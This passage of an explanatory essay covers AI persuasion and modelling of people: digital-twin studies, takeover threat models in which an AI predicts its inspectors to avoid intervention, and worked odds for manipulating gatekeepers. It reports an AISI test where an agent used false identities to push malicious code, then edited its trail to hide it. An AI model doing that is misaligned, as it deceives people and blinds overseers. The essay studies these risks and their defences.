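In the bottom row of the table, information about the listener more than doubled o3's success rate, whereas personalisation had only a small effect in the 2025 study. But the o3 figures come from just 18 games with the information and 23 without it, and the difference is no longer statistically significant when the researchers include games they had originally excluded. The tasks also differ. In the game, revealing one fact too many can stop the AI from persuading the listener, so it helps to know which facts to leave out, whereas in an ordinary political argument the AI can use every fact that supports its side.

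### Predicting which message a person will like

Personalisation might work better if a model could predict a person's response to each message, instead of relying on her age or party. Han, Devkota and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins*, tried this with 301 young American smokers who wanted to quit. Each rated ten messages on a five-point scale for how good the content was and how much it would help. The researchers gave language models each smoker's profile and ratings of seven messages, then asked the models to predict the ratings of the other three.

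The best twins predicted the exact rating 45–49% of the time, depending on the question. Other methods, including language models given only the person's characteristics, were right at most 39% of the time. When the researchers merged the five ratings into positive, neutral and negative, the best twins were right 66–75% of the time.

This is a clear improvement, but the comparison favours the twins, because the other methods didn't have the person's seven earlier ratings. Someone who calls seven messages "very good" will probably say the same about the next three. A twin can predict that without identifying which message suits her best, which is what a persuader needs to know. Han and colleagues didn't compare the twins with a rule that repeats each person's usual rating, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement would help a persuader choose between messages.

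The study did test whether the models could pick out good messages. Real smokers rated the messages with the highest predicted ratings above randomly chosen ones, and less than half a point below the best possible selection. But this tested whether the models could find messages that people liked on average, not the right message for each person. The study also measured only what smokers thought of the messages, not whether they smoked less.

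### From one conversation to a long relationship

There is fairly good evidence that, in a single conversation between strangers, a persuader gains more from giving the listener plenty of information and from general training in persuasion than from having a short file on the listener. Much less is known about an AI that talks to the same person every day.

The effects of a single conversation mostly fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. By then, the human persuaders had no detectable effect on opinions, and neither they nor the AI had a detectable effect on donations. The researchers say future work should test whether repeated conversations sustain or increase these effects. Some participants had several conversations, but within each experiment these covered different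 issues.

An AI companion could keep renewing an effect before it faded. *Artificial Influence* (2023) argues that AI systems have an advantage because they never get tired and can contact someone as often as works best. A companion might also be more persuasive because people trust it. Messages from people we know can be unusually effective, but the AI and its human rivals in the 2026 experiments were all strangers to their listeners.

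A long relationship would also give an AI companion much better data than age and party, such as what a user has already said about similar questions and how she responded to earlier attempts to persuade her. Those responses may be less useful than they sound if the companion sees only whether each attempt succeeds. In the invented example, suppose the charity keeps sending message A to a woman of unknown type, and each attempt has the same chance of success as the first. A failure is only slightly more likely if she is type 2 (94%) than if she is type 1 (88%), so the charity would need eight failures in a row before B became the better choice. A companion could learn faster by noticing which arguments the user asks about, repeats or gets annoyed by.

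To test whether knowing the individual makes an AI more persuasive, two groups would need to talk to the same AI for the same number of hours over several months. The AI would remember everything each person said in one group and start afresh every day in the other. It would then try to change people's minds about the same issues in both groups. The difference in how much people changed their minds would show how much more persuasive the AI became by knowing them.

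## What danger would much better models of people create?

The persuaders described so far were after a click, a donation or a change of opinion. Some researchers fear something much worse: an AI system whose aims conflict with human interests, and which uses its knowledge of people to stop them getting in its way. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Developers build a very capable system with harmful aims, most likely by mistake.
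2. People could still stop it. Its overseers can inspect its work, officials can order a shutdown, and the public can refuse to cooperate.
3. If the system can predict how all these people would respond to each action open to it, it can choose actions that nobody will object to until it is too late.

The last step uses the steering loop again, this time to maximise the chance that nobody intervenes. Anna Gausen's talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* describes influence over people as a critical juncture in many other AI risks, including loss of control. A system with harmful aims would be more dangerous if it understood people well, though whether developers are likely to build such a system is a separate dispute.

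### Inspectors who are easy to predict

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant made an early and careful case for worrying about AI systems that model people. They imagine asking an advanced AI to design a city's transit system. Inspectors first test the AI on invented cities, and its plans look sensible. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that how far the inspectors should trust the plans depends on whether the AI has a model of the inspectors.

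Suppose, for example, that there are 1,000 possible plans. Ten are good and look good to the inspectors, 40 are bad but look good, and 950 are obviously bad. One system has information about transit but none about the inspectors. It picks a good plan 60% of the time and otherwise picks a bad one at random. The inspectors reject nearly all of the bad plans it picks, so their approval raises the chance that a plan is good from 60% to about 97%. Another system picks at random among the 50 plans that it correctly predicts the inspectors will approve. Only ten of those are good, so the chance is 20% both before and after the inspection. The inspectors learn nothing from inspecting the plan, because the system had already used a prediction of their judgement to choose it.

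Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject. They admit that keeping the system ignorant of people doesn't remove the problem, because developers who keep fixing a system until they see no more flaws also favour flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this effect to be much weaker, though, because it happens only when someone inspects a result.

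Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about ordinary bugs. If a programmer swaps a plus for a minus in a system built to satisfy human preferences, the system may act to frustrate them. The same mistake in a system built to solve abstract puzzles would do less harm. "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space", they write, meaning that a small change could turn one into the other. Williams and colleagues' finding that chatbots learned to target gameable users gives this some support, but only in simulation. Kumar and Garrabrant say that their arguments aren't decisive.

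Two of their concerns are unrelated to manipulation. A very detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer. A system that predicts people with goals might also come to contain a part that pursues its own goals, although they think human models raise this risk only slightly.

### Persuasion without a plot

*Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021) describes a danger that doesn't require an AI with aims of its own. Governments, advertisers and ideological groups already spend heavily on influencing people, but the cost of personal attention limits them. Friends and partners probably influence us far more than adverts do, and hiring a charismatic friend for every voter would be too expensive. An AI companion could play that role cheaply.

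Barnes fears that movements which use such tools to keep their members would outgrow those that don't. People would then have good reason to keep themselves and their children away from everyone else's AI. In the worst case, society would split into isolated groups that can't cooperate, or an authoritarian government would become almost impossible to remove.

She put rough odds on three kinds of persuasive AI being feasible, with about $100 million of dedicated effort, at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning:

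- 15% for an AI that about half of people would trust over any other source for the next few days, after talking to it for as long as they liked, even though someone had warned them that it might lie
- 30% for a companion with about as much influence on a person's opinions as a charismatic, opinionated partner
- 30% for an assistant that people rely on for advice and allow to filter their news

Barnes calls these "very made-up numbers". Her estimate of how much training data a developer could buy is firmer. At $20 an hour, $100 million buys 30 million ten-minute conversations with paid volunteers, who then report what they think. But people don't always believe what they say they believe, and a developer needs follow-up surveys to find out whether the effect lasted.

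She also gave reasons for doubt. Our ancestors had to deal with manipulative neighbours, so evolution has probably left few easy ways to manipulate us. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017, which suggests that no medium of the time could change people's politics quickly. She thought the threat was perhaps a tenth as large as the threat from AI systems seeking power for themselves.

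AI was more persuasive than expert humans in later experiments, but those experiments measured opinions and donations, not whether people came to trust the AI over every other source. They therefore don't settle any of her three bets.

### How much is foresight worth?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think we can expect a superintelligence to win without knowing what it would do. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares it to the chess program Stockfish. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will beat a human opponent, but the opponent can't predict its moves, because that would require playing as well as Stockfish.

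The chess comparison is a good answer to people who dismiss the danger because nobody can describe the exact plan, but it is a weaker reason to expect the AI to succeed. We know that Stockfish beats humans because it has done so repeatedly, in a game with fixed rules, no luck and nothing hidden. There is no similar record for taking over a society, and the chess page contains no argument that an AI would do it by predicting people.

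Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, doubt that the comparison holds. They argue that predictions get worse the further ahead we look, and that the real world is so unpredictable that, not very far ahead, even the best forecaster does no better than a rule of thumb. (Their argument doesn't depend on chaos inside the brain.) They therefore expect AI to be far better than people at tasks with checkable results, such as engineering, but only slightly better at long-term strategy.

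They cite as evidence the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, the heads of large companies 0.85 and mayors 0.6. If raw intelligence were the key to long-term leadership, they argue, the leaders should have scored highest. AI Impacts replies that companies and voters may also want charisma, and may have to accept a little less intelligence to get it. It agrees that an AI's advantage may be smaller than people expect, but sees no reason to think it is close to zero.

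Barak and Edelman are sceptical about "social manipulation". They say that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy knows how little greater intelligence helps. That's a fair point about changing the mind of one particular opponent who badly wants to keep something. But a manipulator may be free to choose whom to approach, and can then ignore anyone that determined to resist.

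*AI will change the world, but won't take it over* also argues that the AI would face people with AI systems of their own, whereas Stockfish plays unaided humans. People's systems would be trained for short, checkable tasks such as securing computers and spotting misinformation, and the paper argues that they would have no reason to develop long-term aims. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of the paper disagrees. If a system somehow acquired a long-term aim during training, it would have a reason to do well on every short task, because poor results would lead the training process to change that aim. Good behaviour in training would then be weak evidence that the system's aims were harmless.

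Another commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay objects that an AI needs to find only one strategy that works, while Barak and Edelman would have to show that no strategy works. How much this matters depends on the kind of plan the AI needs.

### Ten people or two hundred

All the numbers in these examples are invented. Suppose a plan needs ten particular people each to do one particular thing, and the AI's prediction about each of them is right 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten behave as predicted is

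0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

So this plan fails about nine times in ten, even with a model of people that would be remarkable by today's standards.

Now suppose the AI needs only one person, and anyone with the right access will do. Its approach fails with 98% of people. Over 200 independent tries, the chance that it works at least once is

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

The second plan needs almost no ability to predict individuals. It only needs many chances and a low price for failure.

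Real attempts are seldom independent. The AI's predictions about the ten people will tend to be right or wrong together if they depend on its understanding of something that affects all ten. In the extreme case, where it is either right about all ten or wrong about all ten, the first plan works 80% of the time. But shared causes make the second plan less likely to work. If all 200 people work for a company that has forbidden them to answer such requests, trying all 200 is little better than trying one.

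Targets can also warn each other. Suppose each person either agrees, reports the approach or ignores it, and that the first report ends the campaign. The chance of success before anyone reports it then falls sharply:

| Chance that a person agrees | Chance that a person reports it | Chance that the plan works within 200 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 98% |
| 2% | 1% | 67% |
| 2% | 5% | 29% |
| 20% | 5% | 80% |

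In the last row, a much better model of people helps the AI work out whom to approach and what to say, so that 20% agree instead of 2%. The AI would then probably succeed before anybody raises the alarm. A model that could also identify people who won't report anything would help it further.

The table also suggests making reporting easy as a defence. Another defence is to require two people to approve anything dangerous. If each has a 2% chance of agreeing, both will agree only 0.04% of the time, and an AI that tried 200 separate pairs would still have only about an 8% chance of persuading at least one pair. But if the second person signs whatever the first has signed without checking, the AI has to persuade only one person.

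### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running AI agents on a cybersecurity challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It looked up the volunteers who maintain the project, created false online identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

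AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 test runs. Agents based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI found no evidence that these actions caused real-world harm. Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone or forbidden it from doing so. The testers had deliberately given it internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by permitted means. AISI also can't tell to what extent the agent thought the situation was fictional.

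Experts disagree about what to make of this. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She worries more about people who deliberately give such agents the means to do harm. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research studies scheming by AI systems, takes the incident more seriously because agents from several developers have taken unauthorised routes when these looked useful. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says the common failure in the recent incidents was that nobody was monitoring the agents.

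Mitchell is right that the agent had no grand aim of its own, but that is what makes the case worrying, because it turned to deceiving people just to finish an assigned task. The incident is poor evidence that AI can predict people well, since the agent misjudged the person it most needed. It looks more like the plan with 200 tries, in which an agent tries one route after another. AISI says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse result.

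The attempts also weren't independent, which in this case helped the attacker. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts and materials. This gives some reason to doubt Barak and Edelman's hope that people will have AI systems on their side, although these agents were working on a shared task and weren't assigned to guard anyone.

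AISI is tightening controls on internet access and adding monitoring that can block an agent during a test. Neither measure depends on knowing how well the agent understands people.

### Systems that don't model people

Kumar and Garrabrant would like more researchers to build AI that is useful without modelling humans at all. Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI safety, describes a similar idea called the "behaviorist genie", an AI that its designers prevent from modelling minds in more detail than an approved set of simple models allows. Such a system might design a better battery, but it would have no detailed model of the engineer reading the design, which would make it hard for the system to deceive her.

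Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that it is difficult to build useful AI without models of people. People want AI to do what they mean, and it is hard to see how a system could work that out without some model of them. Even neutral tasks contain information about people, since a transit system is designed for human passengers and a set of puzzles reveals something about whoever wrote them. Human oversight adds to the problem because every correction gives the system information about the overseer. A system that knows nothing about people may also lose out to competitors that do.

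Developers have instead trained language models on text that people wrote, and then on people's reactions. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest training an AI in a computer-generated world as a less risky alternative. Such an AI would be of little use as a chatbot, but the idea may still suit specialised systems for science or engineering that don't need to understand people.

Barnes's less drastic proposal is to let AI systems model people but change what developers reward. She advises against training on simple customer feedback, because it teaches a system to tell people what they want to hear. She would instead train for truthfulness and build other systems that warn users about manipulative content. Someone would then have to decide what counts as true or manipulative, and she admits that even a careful attempt could lock in our present biases.

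### Keeping less personal data

Another option is to let an AI learn about people in general but limit what it stores about each person. European data protection law already requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need for a stated purpose, and to delete or anonymise the data once they no longer need it. Such limits could matter a lot for AI companions, because one that doesn't store conversations can't build up the record of earlier answers that helps digital twins most.

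But a chatbot that remembers its users is also more useful to them, so many people will agree to let it keep records. Deleting those records doesn't limit what a system learns within a single conversation, and it doesn't prevent persuasion that works by presenting many arguments and needs no personal data. It also would not have stopped the agent in AISI's test, which looked up the maintainers on the open internet.

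### Developers' own thresholds

Some AI companies have published rules on which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without extra protection. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its list in September of that year. The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets the threshold at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", where severe harm could reasonably result. It gives no figure for "substantially" and calls the threshold exploratory.

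Google DeepMind has begun to test AI for manipulation with human participants. Its method randomly assigns people to a condition without AI, an AI explicitly told to steer them, or an AI without that explicit instruction, then measures their attitudes and behaviour (Google DeepMind, 2026). The tests cover both how often a model tries to manipulate people and how well those attempts work. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's review, objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

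The threshold also covers only part of the argument about catastrophic risk. Google DeepMind treats manipulation as misuse, where a person uses the model to manipulate others. A separate part of the framework covers models that might undermine human control, and the test there is whether a model understands its situation and can get around basic oversight. An AI that manipulated its own overseer would not fit neatly into either part.

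OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion. Its highest level was for a model that could "convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief against their interests (quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*). In April 2025 the company dropped the category. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to reverse. OpenAI would instead address persuasion through the Model Spec (its published rules for how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

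A critic told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake at a time when language models were becoming more persuasive. An anonymous AI safety researcher found it reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release and its dangers are vaguer than those of a biological weapon. Mowshowitz accepts that society has to deal with much of the problem but thinks that this doesn't excuse OpenAI.

The case for dropping the category was partly right, because persuasion usually works slowly and people can often repair the damage. But Hackenburg and colleagues showed that persuasion can be measured, although it is harder to measure how much harm it would do. And an overseer who is persuaded to approve one dangerous request can do irreversible damage in a minute.

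Harmful manipulation has since reappeared in OpenAI's written rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements, names it as one of four systemic risks. The document describes three levels of increasing danger for the other three risks but none for manipulation, and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Relying on monitoring makes sense for a propaganda campaign run by a customer, but less sense for an agent that deceives someone during testing, as happened at AISI.

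OpenAI's rules were still changing in the second half of 2026. In August the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team and split the work among other senior staff, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. In October OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and human agency, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports. The company admitted that its models don't yet fully live up to these values.

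### What European law forbids

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems, whatever a company's own rules allow. The ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The article also bans systems that harm people in a similar way by exploiting their age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

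The ban covers techniques that have this effect even if nobody intended it, so it can apply to chatbots that learn from feedback to manipulate people without being told to. But it may miss much everyday exploitation. The assistants that pushed a hard-up airline customer towards a voucher instead of a refund would have cost her $270, and a court might not call that significant harm.

The Act is poorly suited to the danger in the catastrophic argument, because it punishes companies with fines, which don't deter an AI system with harmful aims. The Act can still give companies a strong reason to look for manipulation before they sell a product. But most of it doesn't apply to research and testing before release, when a company may be using its most capable systems internally.

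Proving a violation could also be difficult. A regulator has to show that someone made a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, which is as hard to check as the effect of the shop's coupon on Tom. A randomised experiment could at least show the average effect, but usually only the company can run one.
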